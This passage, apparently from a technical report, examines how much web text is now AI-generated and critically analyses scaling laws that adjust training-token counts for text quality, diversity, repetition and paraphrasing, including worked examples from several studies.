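Researchers can also track a whole corpus without classifying any page. Among pages published after ChatGPT appeared, Bestvater and colleagues counted 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11.2 in the first half of 2026. Words typical of chatbots, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency. These counts confirm the direction of change, but researchers can't estimate f from them, because people may pick up the same habits from what they read.

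### The share of new pages

The 10% and 33% figures cover all English pages in a crawl, including many that predate chatbots. The share among newly published pages is higher and is a better guide to the text that future crawls will add.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive by the month the archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the longest paragraph of each English page, dropped those under 100 words, and ran the rest through a commercial Pangram detector. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, a public web archive.

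| Study | Pages | Share | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | First archived by mid-2025 | 35% generated or assisted by AI | Share near zero before ChatGPT |
| Bestvater and colleagues | In the July 2026 crawl, with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% with significant signs of AI | About 1% |
| Graphite | Articles published in early 2026 | 50% mostly generated by AI | 1.4% to 1.8% |

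The two 35% figures support each other less than they appear to, because both studies used detectors from the same company and they measured different things. One covers pages from a short period, while the other covers everything published in more than three years. Only 10% to 15% of pages in the Pew sample carried a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

To measure how often detectors miss machine-written articles, Graphite had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each. The detectors missed between 0.07% and 2% on average, and the worst single result was 4.9%. This is an easy test, because the models wrote each article in one step from a summary and nobody edited the result. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), a news report on the study, includes the caveat that many articles now mix human and machine writing.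 Pangram labelled 1.9% of articles as mixed and GPTZero labelled 6.4%, but Graphite did not test how well the detectors recognize edited drafts.

Graphite's estimate of the share of new articles written by models has stayed near 50% since early 2025, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages with AI text was growing faster than before. Both can be true, because if half of new articles are model-written, the share among all pages keeps rising as new pages replace old ones. The acceleration probably also comes from pages that are not articles. About 79% of the increase since late 2021 came from the least-linked sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organizations and individuals.

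The share of AI text in a training corpus therefore depends on which sites a developer keeps. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 29.5% of .com pages in the August 2026 crawl contained AI text, compared with only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. A filter that favours institutional sites would lower f even without an AI-text detector.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that pages the detector attributed to AI were 33% more similar in meaning to one another, as measured by embeddings, than other pages were. They found no relation between the gzip ratio of a month's sample and the amount of AI text in it. This test is limited, but the result is expected because gzip cannot detect shared meaning.

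### Using only crawls from before 2023

Because detectors make so many errors, some researchers filter by date instead. Roberts and colleagues drop every document crawled in 2023 or later so that the natural text in their experiments contains little model output. The remaining pages were all written before 2023, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text rose by only about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2019 and early 2023. The cutoff does not remove older machine-written text, such as automatic translations and pages generated from templates.

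Filtering with a detector can leave a lot of AI text behind. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 English pages, 328 of them with AI text, and the detector finds 72.5% of those and wrongly flags 4.5% of the others. Filtering removes 238 pages with AI text and 30 without. About 12% of the remaining pages (90 of 732) still contain AI text.

The date cutoff has a different drawback because it also excludes pages without AI text. By the same survey's estimate, these make up about three-quarters of the August 2026 crawl, and a developer who stops at 2022 loses all of them except those saved in earlier crawls. The model also learns nothing from the web about later events. This matters little in an experiment that compares fresh and rewritten text, but it makes pre-cutoff text impractical as the only source for a model that the public will use.

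## A scaling law for small models that adjusts tokens for diversity and syntheticity

Diversity and syntheticity scores help a developer only if they predict how well a model trained on the text will perform. In October 2024, Chang and colleagues included both scores in a scaling law for parameter-constrained models. The law is easy to apply because both scores can be computed from the text alone, but their published data support only part of it.

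### The formula and the training runs

The law multiplies the number of tokens in a corpus by a factor that depends on the two scores:

adjusted tokens = U × e^(c₁ × diversity + c₂ × syntheticity)

Diversity is the gzip ratio, and syntheticity is the inverse of the teacher's perplexity. The fitted constants are c₁ = −12.78 and c₂ = 0.64. Chang and colleagues use D for the number of tokens in the corpus before any repetition, which this report calls U. They call the adjusted count "effective training tokens". It differs from the effective token count used elsewhere in this report because it does not equal U for ordinary fresh text and they did not derive it from held-out loss.

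The adjusted count then goes into a formula shaped like the Chinchilla law:

accuracy = E + A/N^α + B/(adjusted tokens)^β

The formula predicts a model's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests of reasoning and common sense. In one of them, HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a short description. Random guessing would score about 35% on average, and the trained models scored between 35% and 49%. Because accuracy rises with model size and data, whereas loss falls, A and B are negative and E is a ceiling on accuracy instead of an irreducible loss. Chang and colleagues limit the prediction to between 0 and 1.

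They drew three corpora from RefinedWeb, a filtered web crawl. The first was a random sample of 11 billion tokens. The second held 7.1 billion tokens of pages selected to resemble the eight tests. The third held 2.5 billion tokens and combined this selection with rewriting by Llama-3 70B. They took subsets of 10% to 100% of each corpus, in steps of 10%, and trained models of seven sizes, from 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on each subset. This gave 210 data points for fitting seven constants.

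| Constant | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| E | 1.1400 |
| A | −0.8546 |
| α | 0.0450 |
| B | −18.3078 |
| β | 0.3683 |
| c₁ (diversity) | −12.7756 |
| c₂ (syntheticity) | 0.6369 |

Predicted and actual accuracies had a correlation of 0.83. Chang and colleagues also tried three other ways of combining the scores, for example raising diversity to a power instead of putting it in an exponential. They report that the version above accounts for 45% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.45), while the others account for 35%, 23% and 19%. All of these figures describe the runs they used to fit the constants. They did not test the law on new runs or give standard errors for their own constants.

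### A worked example

The paper's appendix lists the scores and the results of nearly every run, so a reader can follow the full calculation. The full random corpus has a diversity of 0.3637 and a syntheticity of 0.0264. The exponent is −12.7756 × 0.3637 + 0.6369 × 0.0264, or −4.63, so the adjustment multiplies the token count by e^−4.63, or 0.0098. This reduces the corpus from 11 billion tokens to 107 million adjusted tokens.

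| Full corpus | Tokens | Diversity | Syntheticity | Multiplier | Adjusted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.0B | 0.364 | 0.026 | 0.0098 | 107M |
| Selected | 7.1B | 0.291 | 0.040 | 0.0251 | 178M |
| Synthetic | 2.5B | 0.286 | 0.119 | 0.0280 | 70M |

Only the ratios between the multipliers matter, because a constant factor shared by all of them could be absorbed into B. A synthetic token counts as much as 2.9 random ones, so the synthetic corpus is equivalent to about 7.2 billion random tokens.

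On a logarithmic scale, the diversity term accounts for about 94% of that ratio between the random and synthetic multipliers. The synthetic corpus is more than four times as synthetic as the random one by the teacher's measure, but this alone would raise the multiplier by only 6%. Because c₁ is negative, the law assigns a higher multiplier to text that gzip can compress further, so it mostly rewards low diversity even though it was meant to reward diversity and syntheticity.

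For a model with 500 million parameters trained on the full random corpus, the size term is −0.8546/500^0.045, or −0.646. The data term is −18.3078/(107 million)^0.3683, or −0.020. Adding E to these terms gives a predicted accuracy of 0.474, and the actual accuracy was 0.451.

This calculation counts N in millions. If N is the full 500,000,000, the same constants predict 0.773, which is far too high. But counting in millions makes predicted accuracy rise almost twice as fast with model size as it really did across the 207 runs in the appendix. Using the full parameter count and lowering E from 1.14 to about 0.815 fits best. This predicts 0.448 for the example and reduces the typical error over all the runs from 2.6 percentage points to 1.5. The other constants are then almost exactly the ones least squares would choose, so the published value of E is probably a mistake. The multipliers do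 not depend on E or on the units of N.

### What the quality adjustment adds

A correlation of 0.83 corresponds to explaining 69% of the variation, but the figure reported for the same formula is 45%. The two percentages should agree for a least-squares fit with a free constant such as E, so they probably come from different fits.

Even the higher figure is weak evidence about diversity and syntheticity, because most of the variation in accuracy comes from model size. The table compares three formulas on the 207 listed runs. Each formula uses the published exponents and refitted coefficients.

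| Formula | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Model size only | 0.77 | 60% |
| Model size and a plain token count | 0.82 | 67% |
| Model size and adjusted tokens | 0.84 | 71% |

A formula that ignores the training text reaches 0.77. Counting tokens raises this to 0.82, and adjusting for diversity and syntheticity adds another 0.02. Chang and colleagues attribute the strong correlation to their choice of a data-agnostic compression score and a capable teacher, but in this comparison those choices contribute little to it.

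The adjustment also has little effect on individual predictions. If the 11 billion random tokens had the synthetic corpus's multiplier, predicted accuracy would rise by only about 0.65 points at every model size, whereas measured accuracy on the random corpus rose by 10 points between the smallest model and the largest.

### Accuracy on the three corpora

The raw results are more informative than the fitted law. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the models trained on each full corpus.

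| Parameters | Random, 11.0B tokens | Selected, 7.1B tokens | Synthetic, 2.5B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25M | 38.3 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| 50M | 36.4 | 41.1 | 38.5 |
| 75M | 38.7 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| 125M | 40.9 | 42.9 | 43.4 |
| 350M | 43.8 | 45.6 | 44.9 |
| 500M | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| 1.5B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 45.3 |

At 125 million parameters, a synthetic corpus of 2.5 billion tokens beat a random corpus of 11 billion by 2.5 points. The two performed equally well at 500 million parameters, and the synthetic corpus was 3 points behind at 1.5 billion. The selected corpus had a third fewer tokens than the random one and beat it at every size, but its lead shrank from 4.7 points at 50 million parameters to 0.6 at 1.5 billion.

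The law cannot reproduce the reversal. Model size and adjusted tokens are in separate terms, so the law predicts higher accuracy for the corpus with more adjusted tokens at every model size. It ranks the selected corpus first, the random one second and the synthetic one third, with a gap of 0.34 points between each corpus and the next, whether the model has 25 million parameters or 1.5 billion.

The appendix also allows a direct estimate of how many random tokens each synthetic token was worth, by finding the random subset that gave the same accuracy. At 1.5 billion parameters, the synthetic corpus matched random subsets of 3.3 to 4.4 billion tokens, so each synthetic token was worth between 1.3 and 1.8 random ones. At 500 million parameters, it matched a subset of roughly 10 billion tokens, or four random tokens for each synthetic one. At 125 million parameters, no random subset matched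 it. Models trained on random subsets levelled off near 41% accuracy at about 4 billion tokens, while the synthetic corpus gave 43.4%. The multiplier of 2.9 is therefore a rough average of a value that varied widely with model size.

### Repetition, test-like text and unstable scores

Chang and colleagues gave every run the same amount of compute. Their settings (32 processors, 100,000 steps and 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens per processor) come to about 105 billion training tokens per run, so models trained on smaller corpora went through them more times. They made 9.5 passes through the full random corpus, 15 through the selected one and 42 through the synthetic one. The paper reports a maximum of 48 epochs, which matches the 20% random subset of 2.2 billion tokens, but the same calculation gives about 420 epochs for the smallest synthetic subset, which has 250 million tokens.

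Repetition on this scale seriously harms larger models. Each run with 1.5 billion parameters had 70 training tokens per parameter, and at that ratio Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that repeats fall to half value at seven or eight epochs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the full synthetic corpus had a training loss of 0.41 and an evaluation loss of 9.53, so it had memorized its training text. Its poor accuracy may therefore come from 42 epochs on a small corpus rather than from any defect in rewritten text. The law has no term for epochs, so β reflects both the harm from repetition and the shortage of text.

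The eight tests on which the law predicts performance also favour the synthetic corpus. They consist largely of common-sense questions, which the rewriting prompt also asked for, and the selected pages came from a search for text resembling the tests. Such a search can help a lot. *Target-Aware Language Modeling via Granular Data Sampling* (2024) reports that models trained on about 1% of RefinedWeb, chosen by matching short word sequences, did as well on eight benchmarks as models trained on all of it.

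At 125 million parameters, the synthetic corpus gave higher accuracy than the random one but a worse evaluation loss, 4.71 compared with 3.34. The random corpus had the lowest evaluation loss at all seven model sizes. If Chang and colleagues had defined adjusted tokens through loss, as most of the literature does, their synthetic and selected tokens would have counted for less than random ones.

The diversity scores are unstable. Random samples of the same web text should compress about equally well whatever their size, because gzip detects only nearby repetition. But the ten random subsets score between 0.364 and 0.463, a difference that alone changes the multiplier by a factor of about 3.6. The 90% subset counts as 27 million adjusted tokens, while the full corpus, which is only 11% larger, counts as 107 million. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 49.2% accuracy when trained on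 the subset and 48.2% when trained on the full corpus.

The selected corpus has a similar jump. Its diversity score is 0.362 for every subset from 10% to 90% and 0.291 for the whole corpus. If the whole corpus also scored 0.362, selected text would have almost the same multiplier as random text, and the diversity score would do little more than distinguish the synthetic subsets from the others. There are only three corpora, and the synthetic one has both the lowest diversity and the highest syntheticity, so the data can hardly separate the two effects. The value of c₁ therefore does not show that low diversity helps in general.

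The sign of c₁ has an absurd implication for repeated text. If a developer pasted a second copy of every paragraph directly after the first, gzip would compress the copies to almost nothing and the diversity score would halve. For the random corpus, the multiplier would then grow about tenfold and the adjusted token count about twentyfold, though the text would contain nothing new. The law shouldn't be trusted this far outside the range of scores in the fit, but the direction is the same within that range. Removing duplicates would usually raise the diversity score and so lower the adjusted count, even though Chang and colleagues describe deduplication as a way to improve quality.

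The table of results also contains errors. For the 25-million-parameter model, the 10% random subset and the 10% synthetic subset have exactly the same training loss, evaluation loss and accuracy, and so do the two 20% subsets. The random entries are probably copies of the synthetic ones, because their training losses, 1.36 and 1.42, are close to those of the other synthetic runs at that size, while the other random runs have losses of about 3.15. Three of the 210 runs are missing from the table. Errors in so few runs would change the constants only slightly.

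Two findings hold up. First, tokens from the synthetic corpus raised scores on these tests more than a similar number of random tokens did. With 2.0 to 2.3 billion tokens of each and nearly equal numbers of epochs, models from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters scored 1.6 to 3.9 points higher when trained on the synthetic text. Second, the advantage of better-targeted text over a larger quantity of ordinary text shrank as models grew. Chang and colleagues also draw the second conclusion and advise that larger models need more tokens above all, but their formula does not express it.

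No group appears to have repeated the experiment or refitted the law to new data. Later papers cite it in passing, and one, *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025), mistakenly lists it as a law in which higher syntheticity means lower quality, although c₂ is positive.

### Quality as the share of clean text

Subramanyam and colleagues propose a simpler correction, with a single quality score Q between 0 and 1:

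L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

They controlled Q themselves instead of estimating it from real text. In the language-modelling experiment, they took between 100 million and 10 billion tokens of web text and damaged up to half of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. Q is the fraction of documents they left intact. They trained one small model on each of 21 combinations of corpus size and Q, with three random samples of the text for each, and fitted a γ of about 0.40. A parallel experiment on English-to-German translation gave about 0.17 to 0.19.

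For language modelling, they are wrong to interpret a γ below one as a sign that models tolerate corruption well, with effective data shrinking more slowly than quality. In their formula, the loss depends on D^β Q^γ, which equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so the effective token count is D × Q^(γ/β). Since β is 0.396 and γ is 0.40, the exponent γ/β is about 1.0, and effective tokens fall in direct proportion to the clean share. A corpus of 10 billion tokens with a quarter of its documents damaged is worth about 7.5 billion clean tokens, so the damaged documents contribute about nothing. Their interpretation does hold for translation, where the exponent is about 0.7.

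This experiment cleanly measures one kind of damage, but real web pages rarely contain random tokens. It also covered only one model size per task, so it cannot show whether the harm from poor text depends on model size, a dependence that Chang and colleagues' law gets wrong.

### Quality tiers and repetition in one measure

*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses two of the main weaknesses in the 2024 law by counting repetition explicitly and testing its predictions on runs that were not used for fitting. The team, at ByteDance, began with 3.7 trillion tokens of deduplicated English web text. They scored every document for quality with two existing classifiers and sorted the documents into six tiers: the top 5%, the next 15%, and four tiers of 20% each. Their training mixtures left out the lowest tier and took different amounts from each of the others.

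The law adds up the "information" that a model gains from each tier:

information = Σ q × U_t × ln D × (1 − e^(−λk/ln D))

Here U_t is the number of fresh tokens the model reads from the tier, k is the average number of times it reads them, and D is the total number of training tokens. The weight q is the value of a token from that tier. It is 1 for the top tier and falls by a factor of e^0.922 with each step down, giving 0.40, 0.16, 0.06 and so on. The rate λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. It grows slowly with model size, so a larger model gets less from each repeat.

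By the paper's formulas, a model with 1.2 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, which gives a λ of about 3.2. With 106 billion training tokens, ln D is 25.4, so λ/ln D is about 0.126, and each reading of a text is worth about 88% as much as the one before. After about seven readings, a token from the top 5% has lost 60% of its value, and another reading of it is worth no more than a fresh token from the next tier. This rate corresponds to a ceiling M of about 7.4 in the 2023 discount law, close to the 7.8 that Lovelace and colleagues got when they refitted the law to their own runs.

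The last step converts information into loss:

loss = 3.7373 × information^(−0.0441)

Liu and colleagues calculate this loss from accuracy on five benchmarks rather than using ordinary held-out loss. They convert the accuracy to a perplexity because perplexity varies more smoothly. They fitted the law to 27 runs, which covered three mixtures and nine model sizes from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

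They then predicted the loss for new mixtures and for models of up to about 7 billion parameters and 425 billion training tokens. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. These errors are small partly because the exponent is only 0.0441, so doubling the information lowers the loss by only 3%. An error of 0.15% in loss corresponds to an error of about 3.5% in information, and an error of 0.96% to about 24%. The predictions are still good, but the count of information is much less exact than the predicted loss.

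Choosing a mixture is a harder test than predicting loss because the candidates differ so little. On 25 new mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.76. Liu and colleagues also searched 100,000 random mixtures for the one with the lowest predicted loss for a 2.5-billion-parameter model. A model trained on that mixture beat those trained on the fixed mixtures they used for comparison. The chosen mixture took 50% of its tokens from the top tier and 49% from the second.

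The table gives some of the best mixtures that the law predicts for a pool of 500 billion fresh tokens. The last column shows how many times the model would read the top tier.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Top 5% | Next 15% | Next 20% | Readings of the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B | 500B | 62% | 38% | under 1% | 12 |
| 7B | 500B | 50% | 49% | 1% | 10 |
| 1.2B | 1,000B | 50% | 49% | 1% | 20 |
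| 7B | 1,000B | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

Smaller models and shorter training runs should concentrate on the best text, and variety should increase with model size and run length. The trend with model size agrees with the raw results of Chang and colleagues, where targeted text helped small models most, and with the finding that larger models tolerate fewer repeats of a fixed amount of text. Liu and colleagues did not train models on these mixtures, so the exact percentages are untested.

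The law cannot describe overfitting, because information always increases with more readings and so the predicted loss cannot rise. Model size enters only through λ, which works because the number of training tokens grew in step with model size in the fitted runs. When Liu and colleagues trained models on about five times the compute-optimal number of tokens instead of 1.9 times, the results fell on a second curve parallel to the first, so two runs with the same information can have different losses. They say they have no theoretical explanation for the shift, and they did not test other ways of dividing the text into tiers.

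The weights appear to transfer to similar text. A smaller experiment on RefinedWeb gave a drop of 0.93 per tier, compared with 0.92 on the original corpus, and the law predicted the losses for a new mixture to within 0.36%. Both corpora come from the same public web crawl. Neither experiment included rewritten text, so the law weights human text by quality but does not provide a weight for paraphrases.

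Other evidence on diversity points in the opposite direction from Chang and colleagues' constant. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied more than 400 models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models* and named high data density, meaning text crowded with similar material, as one reason returns to scale slow down. If they are right, compressible text should count for less as training grows.

### Which terms of the law text quality changes

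Chang and colleagues, Subramanyam and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all assume that better text acts like more text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* by letting every constant in the scaling law vary between datasets. They built 23 datasets, together called QualityPajama, from one web crawl. They made fourteen by filtering the crawl, for example by removing duplicates or pages with few links from other sites. The other nine contained rewrites by Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters for one epoch each, and fitted a separate Chinchilla law to each dataset.

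They found that the choice of text affected all five constants. The table gives their results for web text mixed with rewrites in question-and-answer form.

| Training text | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 3,367 | 0.38 | 4,202 | 0.321 | 1.42 |
| One-third rewrites | 5,445 | 0.41 | 4,791 | 0.341 | 1.41 |
| Two-thirds rewrites | 14,201 | 0.48 | 4,194 | 0.337 | 1.53 |
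| Rewrites only | 14,378 | 0.47 | 1,586 | 0.291 | 1.43 |

A multiplier on tokens could change only the data term, which depends on B and β. But A and α, which set the size term, differ just as much between web text and rewrites. For a model with one billion parameters, the size term is about 1.28 for web text and 0.85 for rewrites, and no adjustment to the token count can produce that difference. If the difference is expressed as a token multiplier anyway, the multiplier varies with model size. By these constants, 20 billion tokens of rewrites are worth roughly 170 billion tokens of web text to a model with 200 million parameters and roughly 90 billion to one with 3 billion. Both figures are very approximate because the published exponents are rounded, but they show why a single multiplier, such as Chang and colleagues' 2.9, would fit some model sizes and fail at others.

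Ardalani and colleagues criticize the 2024 law for adjusting the token count while leaving the rest of the formula unchanged. They also found that the loss curves of different datasets often crossed, so the dataset with the lowest loss in small runs did not always have the lowest loss in large ones. The ranking of datasets also depended on whether the developer was limited by compute, text or model size.

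Their largest numbers are less certain because they depend on extrapolating fitted curves. They calculate that, at the compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best number of tokens per parameter could differ by a factor of 182 between datasets. But their largest runs on filtered text had at most 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, which takes about 20,000 times less compute. They also report that removing exact duplicates cut the data by 17% but the compute needed by a factor of 100.

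Those curves give unstable values of E, the term that matters for extrapolation. The fitted E was 0.05 for the deduplicated text and 0.50 for the same text before deduplication, both far below the usual value for web text. In an appendix, Ardalani and colleagues report that 59% of their 299 pairings of training and test text gave an E below 0.1, which they call incompatible with theory. This happened more often when fewer runs were available or when the test text differed from the training text. Across the filtered datasets, the coefficients also tended to rise with their exponents, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. Part of the variation in each constant is therefore a side effect of the fitting, because a higher coefficient with a higher exponent can describe nearly the same curve.

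To check how much this mattered, they refitted the laws with a penalty that kept E close to a theoretical estimate. The general trends across datasets remained, and they conclude that text quality changes the exponents and coefficients. The comparison supports the direction of the effects but not the factors of 100 and 182, which depend on the exact values.

The constants also depend partly on the test text. Ardalani and colleagues measured loss on different kinds of text, such as legal documents, books and patents, and found that rankings of the filtered datasets by their constants were only moderately consistent, with average rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.46. Rankings of the rewritten datasets were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 for every constant except E. A ranking of filters made on one kind of test text may therefore not carry over to another, even with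 a separate law for each corpus, which took about 100 training runs per dataset.

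## Paraphrased text counted as a fraction of fresh text

Fitting a separate scaling law to every corpus takes many training runs. Qin and colleagues instead keep one law for fresh text and add a formula for how much each extra token from repeating or rewriting that text is worth.

### Making more text from the same documents

To rewrite a corpus, a developer prompts an instruction-following model, called the generator, to restate each document's content in another form. The generator picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce dozens of different versions of one page. The developer then mixes these versions with the originals.

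For example, Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, rewrote a page about the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert opinion that the American military developed in the 1950s and 1960s. The new version is a question about where the method came from, with a one-line answer. It adds no facts, but a model that has memorized the page's wording still can't predict the new version just by recalling that wording.

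### A ceiling that depends on model size and text

Qin and colleagues call repeated and paraphrased tokens "derived" tokens. With V derived tokens, their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + ηV)^β

where η is the worth of a derived token as a fraction of a fresh one. With r = V/U, the number of derived tokens per fresh token, they set

η = (M/r)(1 − e^(−r/M))

M = K (U/N)^ρ N^σ

For repetition, r is the number of extra epochs, k − 1. The discount then has the same exponential form as that of Muennighoff and colleagues, except that the ceiling M varies with model size and with fresh tokens per parameter instead of being constant.

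Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens from Dolma 3, an open training corpus, and on 30 million to 120 billion derived tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model paraphrased each document up to 16 times, as questions, mathematics or encyclopedia text, lists of frequently asked questions, or tables. The researchers trained each model on the originals and paraphrases in a single epoch. They did not count the compute used to generate the paraphrases. The whole study took more than 250,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors.

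The fitted constants for fresh text are E = 1.35, A = 205, α = 0.283, B = 16,597 and β = 0.435. The table gives the constants for the ceiling, with 95% intervals where legible in the published table.

| Strategy | ln K | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 10.93 (9.7 to 13.5) | −0.42 (−0.71 to −0.15) | −0.41 (−0.55 to −0.35) |
| Paraphrasing | 30.50 | −1.52 | −1.30 (−1.35 to −1.26) |

Letting the ceiling vary improved the fit. When Qin and colleagues left out each multi-epoch run in turn and predicted its loss from the others, the typical error was about 2.0% with a varying ceiling and 2.8% with a constant one. The exponential shape matters less, because two other curves that level off at the same kind of ceiling gave errors of 1.9% and 2.1%.

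### Working the law

A model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter has 12 billion fresh tokens. For repetition, ln M is 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln(600 million), or 1.38, so M is about 4.0. Three extra epochs give r = 3, and the extra effective data is 4.0 × (1 − e^(−3/4)), or 2.11 times the fresh text. Four epochs over 12 billion tokens count as about 37 billion tokens instead of 48 billion, and η is 2.11/3, or 0.70.

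The same calculation for paraphrases gives an M of about 0.7. Adding 36 billion paraphrased tokens, three for each fresh one, would raise the effective count from 12 billion to only about 20.5 billion, and adding a hundred times as many would hardly raise it further. The predicted loss is 2.40 nats per token with 48 billion fresh tokens, 2.44 with the repeats and 2.57 with the paraphrases.

The next table applies the constants to other models at 20 fresh tokens per parameter. The last two columns give the ratio of effective to fresh tokens when there are three derived tokens per fresh token.

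| Parameters | M, repetition | M, paraphrasing | Effective, repetition | Effective, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 13.6 | 35 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 100M | 8.3 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 600M | 4.0 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 3B (extrapolated) | 2.1 | 0.09 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 7B (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 | 2.3 | 1.03 |

Paraphrasing can add more effective tokens than repetition in models with fewer than about 94 million parameters, and fewer in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, paraphrasing a 140-billion-token corpus could add at most about 4 billion effective tokens. Qin and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing stops being useful at about that model size.

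If the amount of fresh text stays the same while the model grows, the ceiling barely changes for repetition and rises for paraphrasing. Multiplying out the formula for the ceiling gives M = K × U^ρ × N^(σ−ρ). For repetition, the exponent on N is −0.41 + 0.42, or 0.01, so the ceiling depends almost entirely on the amount of fresh text. For paraphrasing, the exponent is 0.22. With 12 billion fresh tokens, the paraphrasing ceiling is 0.7 at 600 million parameters and 1.2 at 7 billion. Larger models do worse in the table because they are paired with more fresh text, which leaves less for derived text to add.

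### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

Such a law is most useful if developers can fit it to small models and use it to predict the losses of larger ones. Qin and colleagues tested this by fitting the law to their models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicting the losses of models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was 7.9%, compared with 4.8% on the runs used for fitting. When they added the 60-million-parameter models to the fit, the error on the larger models fell to 4.9%.

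They describe this as a clean transfer, which is fair for forecasting loss but generous for counting tokens, because a 7.9% error at a loss of 2.5 nats is about 0.2 nats, half the data term of the 600-million-parameter model after four epochs.

The fitted constants also depend on which runs are included. Qin and colleagues write that β settles within 0.03 of its final value once the fit includes the 60-million-parameter models, but their table lists 0.35, 0.35 and 0.49 for the three larger fitting sets, all more than 0.03 from the final value of 0.435. They also dropped the 15 worst-fitting of 356 runs, all from models with 14 or 30 million parameters, which raised β from 0.30 to 0.44. With a larger β, the same difference in loss corresponds to a smaller difference in tokens.

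The 7-billion-parameter figure is subject to all of this uncertainty and also extrapolates far beyond the data. It applies to a model nearly 12 times the size of the largest they trained, with almost five times as much fresh text as they ever used. It also depends on a power law with steep exponents. In a later 22-billion-parameter run by Roberts and colleagues, adding rewrites still lowered the loss, which is evidence against the figure.

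### The disagreement with Chai and Xiong

In Qin and colleagues' fits, derived tokens lose value as fresh tokens per parameter (U/N) rise. Chai and Xiong compared each repeated run with measured runs on fresh text and found that repeats gain value as training tokens per parameter (D/N) rise. These findings conflict despite the different ratios, because D is k times U, where k is the number of epochs, so both ratios rise together when k is fixed.

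The two studies disagree more in some cases than in others. The table compares them after eight epochs, using the law's value for a model with 100 million parameters and the measured average over models with 23 to 361 million parameters.

| Training tokens per parameter (D/N) | Fresh tokens per parameter (U/N) | η from the law of Qin and colleagues | η measured by Chai and Xiong |
|---|---|---|---|
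| 5 | 0.6 | 0.91 | zero or below |
| 300 | 37.5 | 0.61 | about 0.65 |

The studies nearly agree about long training runs. But for models with less than one fresh token per parameter, one study finds that repeated text is almost as good as new text, while the other finds that it is worthless.

Chai and Xiong's main explanation is that inverting a fitted law magnifies small errors in loss, especially in long runs. In the 600-million-parameter example, the data term after four epochs is 0.42 nats, and the law's typical error for repeated runs is 3.5% of the loss, or about 0.085 nats. A run with a loss 0.085 nats above the prediction would count as 24 billion effective tokens (η = 0.3) instead of 37 billion, and one 0.085 nats below would count as 63 billion (η = 1.4). Fitting one formula to hundreds of runs averages out much of this scatter, but an error that changes steadily with the amount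 of text would show up as a trend in η.

When Chai and Xiong inverted a law fitted to their own runs, they got no consistent trend, while Qin and colleagues got a falling one. Magnified errors can hide a rise, but they don't explain why η was so high for the models with the least text.

Weight decay, which Chai and Xiong also mention, explains that better. Qin and colleagues tuned it, trying strengths up to 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used none. Strong decay reduces overfitting, which does the most harm where there is least text per parameter, so it should raise η mainly in the short runs, where the studies differ. The formula also contributes to the difference, because a discount law cannot give a negative η. Training the same grid of models with both recipes would settle the question, but neither study did this.

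The law and Chai and Xiong's estimates also differ on how η changes with model size when the amount of text is fixed. With one billion fresh tokens and four epochs, the law gives an η of about 0.88 for both a 59-million-parameter model and a one-billion-parameter model, while Chai and Xiong's estimates fall from 0.81 for the smaller model to 0.59 for the larger. The published intervals for ρ and σ overlap so much that Qin and colleagues' data may not determine how η depends on model size.

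### Can a rewritten token be worth more than a fresh one?

Under the formula, η never exceeds one, so a derived token can't be worth more than a fresh one. When Qin and colleagues inverted the law, some individual runs gave values above one, which they attribute to errors in the fit for fresh text. Yu and Xiong's rewriting method, SynPro, appears to exceed the limit by more than fitting error would explain.

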